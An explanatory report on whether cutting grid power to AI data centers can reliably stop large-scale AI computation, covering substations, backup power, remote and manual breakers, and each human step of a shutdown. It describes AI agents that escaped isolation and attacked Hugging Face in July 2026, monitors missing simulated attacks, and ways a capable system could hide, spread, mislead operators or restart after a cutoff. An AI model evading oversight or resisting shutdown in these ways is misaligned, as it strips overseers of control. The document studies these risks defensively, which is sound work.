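# Cutting electricity to stop large-scale AI computation: how reliable is the lever?

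## How electricity reaches an AI data center, and the argument for cutting it

An AI data center is a building or cluster of buildings full of specialized chips that train and run AI models. The chips need a constant supply of electricity while they work, and the largest sites now need as much as a big city. The electricity arrives through a few high-voltage connections, each with switches that the utility, the company that owns the local lines, can open to cut the power.

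Some people who worry about the risks of AI base a proposal on these facts. If an AI system became dangerous and its makers could no longer control it, somebody could stop the computation by turning off the electricity. The proposal is attractive because nobody would have to outwit the system. Even a program that plays better chess than any human stops when its computer loses power. Whether the proposal would work in practice depends on engineering, law and money as much as on AI, starting with how much electricity is involved and what route it takes.

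### Training, inference and the size of a megawatt

Developers use the chips for training and inference. Training makes a model by processing vast amounts of data and adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is using the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, report that a large training run can take months of continuous operation, with each server averaging 70 to 80 percent of its rated maximum power. All the chips in a run work in step. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026), in *From Barrier to Bridge*, describe training campuses that draw as much power as a mid-sized city for one synchronized job, with demand that swings by hundreds of megawatts in seconds.

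Inference consists of many separate requests, and running one copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it did. Cutting the power stops the chips, but the finished model is a file that stays on disk, as do the partly trained versions that developers save at intervals during training.

Power is the rate of energy use, and a watt is one joule per second. An LED bulb uses about ten watts, and an electric kettle uses a kilowatt (a thousand watts) or more. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a site that draws 100 MW for a day uses 2,400 megawatt-hours. For anyone who wants to cut the supply, power matters more than total energy, because lines, transformers and switches have to be big enough to carry the power the site draws at every moment, and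 big equipment is hard to hide or improvise.

Newkirk and colleagues start with a server containing eight Nvidia H100 chips, which draws 7.3 kilowatts on average during training and 8.5 at most. A site with 100,000 of these chips has 12,500 such servers, which could together draw about 106 megawatts. With cooling and a 5 percent margin, the site's power system must be able to carry about 131 megawatts.

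Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Tennessee, is several times larger. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a list that the research group Epoch AI keeps up to date, put its capacity at about 946 MW in November 2026, second to the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

Those figures cover the computing hardware but not the cooling. To include cooling, Epoch AI multiplies by about 1.2 at companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 elsewhere, unless it has better evidence about the site. At the higher multiplier, Colossus 2 as a whole could need around 1,300 MW at its peak. The figures are also estimates of capacity, and a site may use less. Epoch AI says its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, which for Colossus 2's computing hardware means between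 about 680 and 1,320 MW.

### From the power plant to the chip

Electrical power is voltage multiplied by current, and a wire loses energy as heat in proportion to the square of the current. For the same power, doubling the voltage halves the current and cuts the loss to a quarter. Grids therefore send electricity over long distances at very high voltage and lower the voltage in stages near the user. American transmission lines run at 138 to 765 kilovolts (kV), according to an archived US Department of Energy page, *electricity grid*. They end at substations, fenced yards where transformers step the voltage down and other equipment switches and protects the lines.

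Most customers get their electricity from a distribution line that leaves a substation and serves a whole district. A circuit breaker in the substation protects each such line, according to CenterPoint Energy's customer guide *How electricity gets to you*. Opening that breaker would cut off everyone on the line. A large data center instead takes its power from the transmission network or the level just below, through one or more substations dedicated to it. This is the arrangement in the generic design that *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026) provides for grid planners to estimate what a new site will need. A single utility substation can be enough below about 100 MW, while larger campuses need several and sometimes new stretches of transmission line.

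In this design, the entrance has the utility's meter, protective equipment, switches for disconnecting the site, and transformers that lower the voltage to about 12 to 35 kV. Cables called feeders then carry the power across the campus to repeating units called power pods. A typical pod supplies 2.5 MW of computing and has its own transformer, switchboard, standby generator and batteries. A site with 500 MW of computing would have 200 pods spread over 34 halls.

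*Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026), a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes the path electricity takes through the building. A transformer lowers the voltage to 480 volts in the United States, or 400 in Europe and Asia. The current then passes through the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries with the electronics to charge and discharge them, and through distribution units and overhead or underfloor conductors to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Fuses and breakers protect each rack. Power supplies in the rack convert the alternating current to direct current at about 48 volts. Converters on the server boards lower the voltage again, usually to around 12 volts according to *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026). Regulators beside the chip then deliver hundreds or thousands of amperes at less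 than one volt.

Electricity changes voltage five times between the transmission line and the chip, and every stage as far as the rack has a way to break the circuit.

### Where the current can stop

Electricity is usually cut with a circuit breaker, a switch strong enough to interrupt a heavy current. Snohomish PUD's *Appendix II*, a glossary from a public utility in Washington State, describes two ways a breaker opens. Protective relays trip it automatically when they detect an overload or a short circuit, and people can open it under normal load, either on site or through SCADA, the remote-control network that utilities use for their equipment. System operators also routinely work line switches remotely. OSHA's *Electric Power Generation, Transmission, and Distribution eTool*, a guide from the US workplace-safety agency, describes control-center operators using these switches to move heavy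 loads from one line to another or to restore customers after an outage.

| Where the circuit opens | Typical voltage | What loses its supply | What can still feed the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakers where the site meets the grid | Transmission or just below | The whole site, once every connection is open | Batteries, then generators |
| A feeder on the campus | About 12 to 35 kV | One pod | That pod's batteries, then its generator |
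| Emergency shutoff for a computer room | 480 V or below | Computers and cooling in that room | Nothing, if it also disconnects the batteries |
| Breaker at a rack | 480 V or below | One rack | Batteries inside the rack, where there are any |

A few switches near the point where electricity enters a data center control power to much of its computing equipment. In the 500 MW design by Challa and colleagues, power enters through four very large transformers, one of them a spare. Further down there are 200 pod transformers and 2,400 distribution units. Anyone trying to shut down the whole site would find it easier to open a few breakers at the entrance than to disconnect equipment hall by hall.

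The last column of the table shows why cutting the grid supply may not stop a data center. Data centers have batteries and generators because their customers expect them to keep running through power failures. When the grid supply fails, the batteries take over at once. If the grid supply does not come back, the generator starts and an automatic switch connects the pod to it. The same sequence follows whether someone deliberately disconnects the supply at the substation or a tree falls on a line.

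Only a cut between the batteries and the chips avoids this, and American fire-safety rules have led to shutoffs that can make one. Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, which covers rooms of computing equipment, calls for a shutoff that disconnects the computers and their cooling from a single accessible place. *Protecting Information Technology Equipment and the NEC*, an article for electricians in EC&M, notes that a person can use this shutoff to bring down the system even if it has a UPS. Not every computer room has one, because Article 645 is optional. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You* explains that designers may choose to follow it in return for looser rules on other points, and that a room that meets the general chapters of the code needs no such shutoff. The shutoff is also inside the building, so whoever uses it has to be there or have the cooperation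 of somebody who is.

New designs are changing the lower half of the path. A 48-volt rack that draws 100 kilowatts already carries more than 2,000 amperes, and the one-megawatt racks the industry is now planning would carry about 20,000. Lee and colleagues describe a move to direct current at about 800 volts in response, first within the racks and later throughout the building. Some operators also put batteries in each rack in place of a central UPS, so only a switch very close to the chips can cut their power immediately. Direct current is also harder to interrupt, because it lacks the regular drops to zero that help a breaker put out the arc between its contacts when the current is alternating. Song and colleagues therefore want protection in direct-current buildings to meet a stricter design standard. The breakers at the substation are unaffected, since they still handle alternating current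 from the grid.

### From Turing's remark to the AI kill switch

The idea of controlling machines by cutting their electricity is nearly as old as the electronic computer. The mathematician Alan Turing mentioned it in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951. He said one reason people dislike the idea of a thinking machine is that it might think better than they do. Even if humans could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would still feel "greatly humbled" as a species. Turing mentioned turning off the power only as a concession while discussing human pride, and he didn't recommend it as a safeguard or consider whether it would work.

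The idea is now usually called the AI kill switch. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) appeared in *Scientific American* in September 2026, during a week when several heads of AI companies called for slower development. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research institute RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since one can unplug a cable, but that a global one is "an almost impossible thing to do". Vermeer also said that defenders must know where a system is running to contain it with computer security tools.

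Many proposals for a kill switch would have the developer control it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in the summer of 2026, would require the makers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. Another suggestion in Hall's article, from Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, is a chip that works only while it keeps receiving a signal from the authorities. Cutting electricity, by contrast, requires no new hardware, and the switch at the substation does not belong to the developer. A utility can open it without help from the company's staff or software.

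### The argument in five premises

Proponents rarely spell the argument out in full. Five premises are enough to carry it.

1. Large-scale AI computation runs only where a large, identifiable supply of electricity arrives.
2. People can cut that supply promptly.
3. Nothing on the site can replace it for long.
4. The computation that matters cannot continue on other hardware.
5. The cost of cutting is bearable.

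Therefore electricity is a reliable lever for stopping large-scale AI computation, whatever the AI's intelligence.

Premises 1 and 2 together mean that someone can find the right power line and cut it off. Premise 3 adds that this will idle the chips, which the generators would otherwise keep running. Premise 4 connects the chips to the AI system itself, which might have copies elsewhere. Premise 5 concerns the people in charge, since even a switch that works perfectly is no use if they would never dare to use it, or would do more harm by using it than the AI would have done.

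The strength of the argument depends on how one defines several of its terms. "Promptly" might mean within seconds if the worry is a system copying itself out of the building, or within days if it is a training run with months to go. "For long" means until the emergency is over, so a generator with two days of fuel matters a great deal in a crisis that lasts an afternoon and much less in one that lasts a month. "The computation that matters" can be a single training run, which needs thousands of chips working together, or any running copy of a finished model. "Bearable" depends on the alternative, because a government convinced that it faces a catastrophe would accept a loss that it would refuse if it only suspected one.

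None of the five mentions what the AI can do. That is the basis for the last words of the conclusion, and for describing electricity as a lever that does not depend on intelligence, meaning that it stops a system equally well however capable the system is. Chips without power do not compute, and no improvement in their software changes that. But the conclusion also covers finding the site, giving the order, the backup supply and the other places where the computation might go.

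The lever is reliable only if all five premises hold for the same site when the power is cut. If someone is 90 percent sure of each premise and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent, so the lever would fail about two times in five. The 90 percent figure is only illustrative, and real doubts about the premises are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows how five fairly safe assumptions can together leave a substantial chance of failure.

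### Stopping, slowing and seeing

So far the lever has meant an emergency stop, which is disconnecting the site where an AI system runs because the system is doing harm or is about to. This works only if all five premises hold within hours or less.

Authorities can also slow the growth of AI computing long before any emergency, by withholding power from new sites or granting it on conditions, such as a duty to install a working shutoff. A new site has to apply for a connection, and the utility and grid operator have to study the request and often build new equipment. This process is already slow enough to limit the industry, for reasons unrelated to the dangers of AI. Song and colleagues estimate that a data center takes 18 to 36 months to build, while the grid work takes 5 to 10 years. They report that getting from plan to connection takes seven years in Virginia, which has more data centers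 than any other region in their comparison, and two and a half years in Dallas.

Slowing requires premise 1 and a longer-term version of premise 3, in which developers cannot run a site permanently on their own power plants. Speed hardly matters, and the harm in premise 5 is easier to accept because hospitals and businesses do not depend on a data center that has not opened. Premise 4 matters in a different form, since a company that cannot get a connection in one place may build in another.

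The remaining use of the electricity supply is to locate the computation. A load of hundreds of megawatts leaves traces such as an application to the utility, a building permit, a substation and rows of cooling equipment on a roof. Epoch AI bases its estimates on such evidence, mainly satellite images, permits and company statements. The utility's meter at the entrance gives a better record of how much power the site draws, but it measures only power. Newkirk and colleagues describe the demand of a training run as flat from hour to hour, with swings of thousands of watts per server that last milliseconds. An hourly reading from a training site would therefore show a steady, heavy load, much like any other busy industrial customer's. Epoch AI adds that one data center may run many jobs at once for different users.

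Seeing an AI data center depends only on premise 1. The other two uses, refusing and disconnecting, depend on seeing, since a utility cannot refuse or disconnect a site that it has not recognized as an AI data center. To recognize one, the utility needs records that it has to collect in ordinary times, when the customer is asking for power and has a reason to answer questions.

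## What it means for a lever not to depend on intelligence

Opening the circuit, the last step of a power cut, stops any computer. But to reach that step, people rely on monitoring software, messages and their own judgement, all of which a capable system might be able to influence.

### A definition

A way of stopping an AI system does not depend on the system's intelligence if it remains just as likely to work when the system becomes more capable and the building, staff and wiring stay the same.

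By this definition, a lever can be unreliable and still not depend on intelligence, as long as its chance of working stays the same as AI systems become more intelligent. A breaker that jams one time in fifty, for example, jams just as often with a chess program running behind it as with a system that can outwit its makers. A software filter that has caught every attack so far may still depend heavily on intelligence, because the next system may find an attack that the filter's designers never thought of. Engineers can therefore measure how often a breaker jams today and expect that rate to hold for future AI systems, but they can't expect the same of the filter's success rate.

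Electricity meets the definition because a chip computes by moving electric charge. A transistor switches when charge flows onto or off an electrode, and each switch takes energy. The chips' main working memory also leaks charge and needs refreshing many times a second, so it loses its contents soon after the power goes off. A more intelligent program may do more useful work per joule, but no program can run without power.

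The physical guarantee covers only complete power cuts. If a site loses a quarter of its power, the effect on the AI system depends on how well its software uses what remains, and a more capable system may use it better.

### The links of a shutdown

To stop a system by cutting its power, people have to notice that something is wrong, find the machines, decide to cut the supply, get the order to whoever can carry it out, open the breaker and keep it open until the danger has passed.

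| Link | What it rests on | How a more capable system could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Monitoring software, and people who read its alerts | Leave fewer traces, or imitate normal work |
| Locate | Records of which machines run what | Spread to other sites |
| Decide | Human judgement | Mislead or persuade the people in charge |
| Order | Phones, networks and ways to prove who is calling | Block or forge messages |
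| Open the breaker | Physics, if a person does it by hand; software, if the command is remote | By hand, no way once the person is there; remotely, take over the control system |
| Keep it open | Locks, guards and human judgement | Convince someone that reconnecting is safe |

Let *p*₁(*c*) be the chance that people notice a system of capability *c*, *p*₂(*c*) the chance that they then locate it, and so on down the table, each on the condition that the earlier links have held. Multiplied together, as with the five premises, they give the chance that the whole shutdown succeeds:

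*P*(*c*) = *p*₁(*c*) × *p*₂(*c*) × … × *p*₆(*c*)

A shutdown can be no more reliable than its least reliable step. Suppose the breaker opens 99 times in 100 regardless of what is running, monitoring detects a very capable system only half the time, and everything else works perfectly. The shutdown then succeeds 49.5 percent of the time, and a perfect breaker would raise that only to 50 percent.

Each step in a shutdown also takes time. Cutting the power helps only if it happens before the system does something a later cut cannot undo, such as copying itself to another site. A high-voltage breaker interrupts the current in less than a tenth of a second, but people may need hours or days for the other steps. A more capable system may do harm sooner, so the shutdown can fail against it even if every step would eventually have worked.

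By the definition above, opening a breaker by hand does not depend on intelligence, and neither does keeping it open with a padlock. The electricity lever as a whole does, because its other links weaken as AI systems improve. How much that matters depends on how far they weaken, and there is now a real case to examine for one of them, noticing a problem.

### Noticing: the attack on Hugging Face

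In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was internally testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, communicated through unauthorized channels and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

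The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports the findings of METR, an institute that evaluates AI systems. Roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board.

Accounts differ on when the attack began. Fortune (2026) dates it from July 9, and later accounts place the attack on Hugging Face itself between July 11 and 13, but they agree that it ended on July 13. According to the software developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), Hugging Face announced on July 16 that autonomous agents had attacked it, and OpenAI got in touch to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On July 19 OpenAI identified an attack on its own Artifactory server, which stores software packages,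 and began to revoke the affected credentials. On July 20 it asked Hugging Face for help in revoking some Hugging Face credentials that had turned up in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realized that the two companies were looking at the same incident.

OpenAI therefore took a week from the end of the attack, and at least nine days from its beginning, to recognize its own agents. The agents were running in the company's own tests, so it could have located them quickly and stopped them without anyone's permission. But it did not know to do so until it connected the attack with them, and for the same reason nobody would have cut the power at the substation.

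The agents were not especially discreet, either. Fortune reports that they took 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed. A more careful system would presumably leave less evidence and take longer to find. It is also harder for outsiders to judge how OpenAI used the week after July 13 than to judge the attack itself. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

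OpenAI has since changed its procedures. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes an AI monitor that reads the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out, and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff have to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule also strengthens the deciding link, because staff who are unsure must now pause the activity. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have been early enough, but the claim is OpenAI's own, and the company already knew the details of the attack when it made it.

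Tests at Anthropic, another AI developer, were less reassuring. The company created 40 simulated attacks and gave its monitor ten chances to catch each one. Axios reports that the monitor missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only 8 of the 40 every time. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several vulnerabilities previously unknown to the company, which has since fixed some of them.

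Both companies use AI to monitor AI, which makes the lever depend on intelligence again. *Option control*, an essay on limiting what a superintelligent system can do, discusses the hypothesis that only a superintelligent agent can stop another from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a position strong enough to take over. If the hypothesis is right, people have to rely on AI guards, and *Option control* warns that those guards could take over themselves if they coordinated. An open breaker stops a system without help from a more intelligent one, which seems to contradict the hypothesis. But if only an AI monitor can tell people when to open the breaker, they still need AI guards and have to trust them.

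### Systems that are hard to switch off without resisting

A system can also defeat a shutdown without hiding or fighting back. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six properties that make a system hard to unplug: rapidity, imperceptibility, robustness, dependence, defence and expansionism. A system with enough of any one of these can be hard to unplug.

Rapidity means that the system gains power or does damage faster than people can react, even if they have access to the switch and are willing to use it. Imperceptibility means that people fail to see the power, or the harmful aims behind it, until it is too late. The two make each other worse, because people can react slowly if they are warned early, or quickly if they are warned late, but they can't manage with both a late warning and a slow reaction. According to the essay, quicker ways to shut down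 data centers would help only a little against rapidity, and building cautiously beforehand is more promising.

Robustness usually comes from good engineering. Software engineers treat it as a serious flaw if one component's failure can bring down a whole service, and they plan explicitly for somebody unplugging some of the machines. A service with copies in several buildings keeps running when one building loses power. Its designers wanted that for their customers' sake, not to protect an AI system from its makers. Anyone who wants to stop the service has to find and cut off every building.

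People who rely on a system for their income, safety or comfort have a reason to oppose switching it off, because they would lose something. The "we" in the essay's title then splits into groups with different interests. The author expected this to be the earliest obstacle in practice, and thought emotional attachment to AI companions might matter as much as economic dependence. A mediocre program that handles a hospital's drug orders can be much harder to switch off than a brilliant one that nobody outside the laboratory uses yet. In such cases the lever fails for reasons unrelated to the system's intelligence.

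The other two properties depend more on a system's capability. Defence covers weapons, hacking, propaganda and legal protection that could block a shutdown or deter people from trying one. Expansionism covers growth and copying, and software is easy to copy. The essay's author doubts that monitoring computing resources would help much once a system was replicating. Vermeer, the RAND scientist who called a global cutoff almost impossible, thinks the other existing tools are also unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread around the world.

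### Designing for an adversary cleverer than the designers

Security engineers are used to defending systems against people who may be cleverer than they are, so they build on facts that no attacker can change. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* (2025), Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater apply this approach to superintelligent AI. They hypothesize that limits from mathematics and physics can support safeguards that work even against such a system.

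Four concepts from computer security help describe the lever. A primitive is a basic building block that rests on physics or mathematics, such as the fact that a chip without power computes nothing. A protocol sets out how the primitives work together, including who may open the breaker and who may close it again. Practices are the real-world constraints that keep a protocol usable, such as the need to staff the substation. A threat model describes exactly what the attacker can do, so here it has to specify whether the AI can read the utility's email, imitate a manager's voice on the phone or take over the control system.

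Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate the approach with two people, Alice and Bob, who exchange a message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. AIvan gains new abilities at each stage, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics. Alice and Bob respond by moving their keys offline, blocking radio signals with metal shielding and adopting encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Their final defence is a one-time pad, a truly random key as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, every message of that length is equally possible, so an eavesdropper learns nothing from the encrypted text except its length, however intelligent it is. But Alice and Bob still have to deliver the key and keep it secret, just as the electricity lever still needs people to notice the danger and reach the breaker.

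The two researchers expect layers of such safeguards to take more of the attacker's time and resources and to make it more likely that somebody notices, but they do not promise perfect containment.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (May 2026), Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University applies their work to emergencies in which people have already lost control of an AI system. He argues that people need not outsmart a superintelligent system if their defences rest on physical and mathematical constraints that it cannot get around. For example, he recommends that all large-scale electricity generation and distribution keep a rapid physical shutdown under human control that nobody can bypass by hacking alone, and that restarting require two people with physical credentials. His framework leaves out detection and verification, so it provides little information about the link that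 failed in July 2026.

Gruetzemacher also wants emergency cutoffs to fail safe, so that a cutoff that has been tampered with disconnects the system. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so if the electricity fails, the rods drop and stop the reaction. Breakers on the grid generally need a signal and stored energy to open, so one whose control circuit has lost power stays closed, which suits a utility whose main worry is an accidental blackout. Some industrial breakers have a release that opens them when a control voltage disappears. A similar device at an AI site could open the breaker whenever a signal from the people in charge stopped arriving. It would also black out the site if the signal failed by accident or an attacker cut the line to cause a blackout. The chip that Nitzberg suggested applies the same principle inside the processor, and Axios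 describes a similar proposal made in 2024 by the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank.

An AI system might also persuade the operators not to cut the power. Vermeer and Heitzenrater regard persuasion as an uncertain method that an AI could not count on and that might expose it, and they suggest requiring several people to authorize sensitive actions. Applying that rule to the power cut itself would make it easier for the AI to prevent. Suppose that an AI system has a 30 percent chance of dissuading each of three engineers from opening a breaker, independently of the others. If all three have to agree to open it, the system needs to dissuade only one of them, and it succeeds 66 percent of the time. If any of the three may open it alone, the system has to dissuade all of them, and its chance is below 3 percent. Closing the breaker again should require several people, as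 Gruetzemacher proposes. The engineers would not really be independent, since the same forged report could fool all three. Letting one person open the breaker also makes a mistaken or malicious shutdown easier.

Safeguards of this kind are hard to get right, and people of ordinary intelligence have already beaten some of them. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached machines that had no connection to the internet. Metal shielding blocks radio signals, but an employee can still carry a memory stick out of the building. Hardening also takes years, because engineers have to re-examine each safeguard as AI improves, and AI may improve faster than they can keep up. A country that wanted to withstand any attack by a superintelligent system would have to protect its weapons, laboratories, water and food at the same time.

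The electricity lever avoids the last of these problems. It needs secure breakers and trained people at a limited number of large sites, a much smaller job than hardening a whole country. Somebody still has to do the work in advance and pay for equipment that may never be used.

Cutting the power does not make it safe to reconnect. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting the emergency measures before removing the threat would bring back the original danger. He imagines a system that has hidden pieces of itself on many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system once the emergency measures are being relaxed. He mentions disabling the networks before restoring power as one precaution. But someone still has to judge whether the system is gone, using the same monitoring that may have missed it in the first place.

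### Opening the breaker by hand or by remote command

Opening a breaker at the substation releases a mechanism, often a charged spring, that pulls the contacts apart. The crew can then open a separate disconnect switch, check by eye that there is a gap in the conductor, and padlock the handle. An AI system cannot remove the padlock from inside a data center.

Opening breakers by hand is slower. Most substations have no permanent staff, so somebody has to drive there, and a large campus may have several connections to open. The crew also has to believe that the order is genuine. Opening a breaker by hand does not depend on intelligence, but every step before it still does.

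A remote command takes seconds, but it passes through computers that an attacker can reach. In December 2015 attackers got into the control systems of several Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened breakers remotely, and a year later malicious software cut the supply from a transmission substation near Kyiv. Both times staff restored the power by operating equipment by hand. A rogue AI system would want to keep the power on, and it could do so through the same kind of access, because whoever controls a utility's control system can also keep a breaker closed, or show operators that it is open when it is still closed. If a remote command failed for this reason, crews could cut the power by hand. To keep that option, a utility needs equipment that still works by hand and crews who have practised using it.

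The two methods work best together, because a remote command can open the breaker at once while a crew sets out to check it and lock it open. OpenAI drew a related lesson from its own incident, writing in its technical report that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting attacks must be robust and independent of one another. A remotely operated breaker is independent of the AI company's software, but not of the utility's.

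### Letting the site's own software cut the load

A data center can also reduce its power use without opening a breaker, by having its software slow or pause the work. Grid companies want large customers to do this when electricity is short. Two field trials have measured how well it works.

Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, tested a program called Emerald Conductor on 256 Nvidia A100 chips in an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona. Most of the team work for Emerald AI, which makes the program. Two local utilities asked for the cluster's power to be cut by 25 percent for three hours during peak demand, with 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp up, and without exceeding the original level afterwards. The cluster did this on May 1 and again on May 3, 2025. In a re-enactment of a Californian power emergency of August 2020,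 it cut power by 15 percent and then a further 10. Across 33 experiments of three to six hours each, with 212 computing jobs, the software met its power target every time.

The program can save power by lowering the power limit on the chips, pausing jobs or giving a job fewer chips. Users label each job with the slowdown they will accept, from none to 50 percent. The program left jobs with the strictest label, such as answering users in real time, untouched and made most of its cuts to training jobs.

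The later trial also tested rapid and unannounced power cuts. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes running the same software for five days on a cluster of 96 newer Nvidia chips in London that drew 130 kilowatts. Britain's National Grid and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, sent 22 requests based on real events, some without any warning. The requests contained more than 200 power targets, and the cluster met all of them. In a replay of an emergency that followed a lightning strike in 2019, its power fell by about 30 percent within 40 seconds. In other tests, the cluster cut its power by 40 percent in about a minute, or held cuts of 10 to 40 percent for two to ten hours.

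In a separate American experiment, Williams and colleagues limited the power of a cluster in Ashburn, Virginia, for three hours while an identical one in Chicago ran normally. Each had 80 chips and was answering requests to the same model. The software that distributes the requests detected that Ashburn had slowed down and sent about a tenth of its traffic to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kilowatts. This is a success for a grid company, but for someone trying to stop an AI system it is a small example of robustness, because the work moved to another city without anybody ordering it.

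The clusters were small, and 130 kilowatts is about one seven-thousandth of the computing capacity that Epoch AI gives for Colossus 2. Even at full scale, the same results would not show that the software could stop an AI system that resisted, because in both trials the software had to keep the important work going and never cut the power by more than 40 percent.

The control software also depends on the computers it controls. In Phoenix it sent its commands to management programs on the same machines that ran the AI jobs. To pause a training job, it relied on the training software to save the job's progress and stop. The power readings came from the chips' own management tool, although the London team also checked theirs against meters on the racks. An AI system that had taken over those machines could ignore the request to pause, or send back false readings while the chips kept running.

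More successful runs would not show that the software works against an adversary either. If failures came at random, a failure rate of 9 percent would produce 33 successes in a row less than one time in twenty, so the Phoenix results are decent evidence that the software rarely fails under ordinary conditions. But an adversary's attempts are not random, because it can look for the rare circumstances in which the software fails and then wait for them or bring them about.

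Software control still suits a system that has gone wrong without resisting, such as a set of programs that keep triggering one another and use more and more computing power. Gruetzemacher calls this accidental loss of control, as opposed to the adversarial kind, and recommends automatic cutoffs that operators can reset quickly. A cut that takes effect within a minute and spares important jobs fits that recommendation well.

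For the adversarial kind, a useful trial would give a team of attackers control of the AI jobs and the machines they run on, and ask them to keep the chips running. The utility would order the power cut and check the result on its own meter at the site's entrance, which the site's software cannot alter.

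## How much power AI work needs, and whether the site can be found

The first premise, that the computation needs a large, identifiable supply of electricity, is true of only some AI work. One copy of a trained model can run on as much electricity as a few dozen houses use. After the building is found, the AI system may still have to be located within it, because a single site can house the computers of several companies.

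### Power at four scales

The largest training runs known in 2025 drew a little more than 100 MW. Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that this would grow 2.2 to 2.9 times a year and reach 4,000 to 16,000 MW by 2030. Computation in the largest runs grows faster, at four to five times a year. Power grows more slowly because the leading chips do about 40 percent more work per joule each year, and because Epoch AI expects runs to last 10 to 20 percent longer each year. Dividing 4.5 (growth in computation) by 1.4 (chip efficiency) and 1.15 (longer runs) gives power growth of about 2.8 times a year, near the top of the forecast range.

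It is hard to tell whether training runs have kept growing at that rate. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* plots the estimates in Epoch AI's model database. In August 2026 the record was still just over 100 MW, when a year of growth should have taken it past 200 MW. The database has power figures for only some models, so the lack of growth probably reflects missing data. Sites certainly kept growing. Colossus 2 reached 1,246 MW in a later count by Epoch AI, making it the largest known AI data center, ahead of New Carlisle.

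A company that serves the public needs power for a fleet of chips, usually spread over many sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its fleet grew from 200 MW at the end of 2023 to 600 MW a year later and about 1,900 MW at the end of 2025. OpenAI also told its investors that Anthropic had about 1,400 MW, though a company's estimate of its competitor may be unreliable. Epoch AI found that the industry's power use was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. At that split, OpenAI would have had about 630 MW for answering users at the end of 2025.

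The power an AI service needs depends as much on what people ask for as on how many people ask. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy spent developing the model. If ten million people each sent ten such messages a day, they would use 60 megawatt-hours, an average of 2.5 MW. An agent reasoning through a task uses far more, about 50 watt-hours for the chips alone, according to an International Energy Agency estimate cited in the Our World in Data article *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*. If the same ten million people each set ten of those tasks a day, the service would need an average of more than 200 MW.

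Nvidia's GB200 rack, a common type in new AI data centers, holds 72 chips. Epoch AI estimates that each chip draws 1,833 watts, including its share of the rest of the server, or 132 kilowatts for the rack. The slightly newer GB300 version draws about 140 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) cites a similar figure from a stock-market filing, in which the owner puts its first group of about 110,000 GB200 chips at 210 MW, or 137 kilowatts for every 72 chips.

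At 130 kilowatts a rack, 100 megawatts would supply about 770 racks. A real site supports fewer because some of the power goes to storage, network equipment and cooling, and some is lost in the power supply. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that 10 gigawatts would support about 51,000 of these racks, or 196 kilowatts per rack with everything included. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site could support about 510 racks.

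One running copy of a model may need only part of a rack. The chips must hold all the model's parameters in memory while it runs, so the model's size sets the minimum number of chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Eight GB200 chips have nearly one and a half terabytes of memory between them and draw about 15 kilowatts, or 22 with overheads. Most leading developers keep the size of their models secret, and a bigger model, or one that has to answer many people quickly, could take the whole rack. Smaller models need much less hardware, and some can run on a desktop computer.

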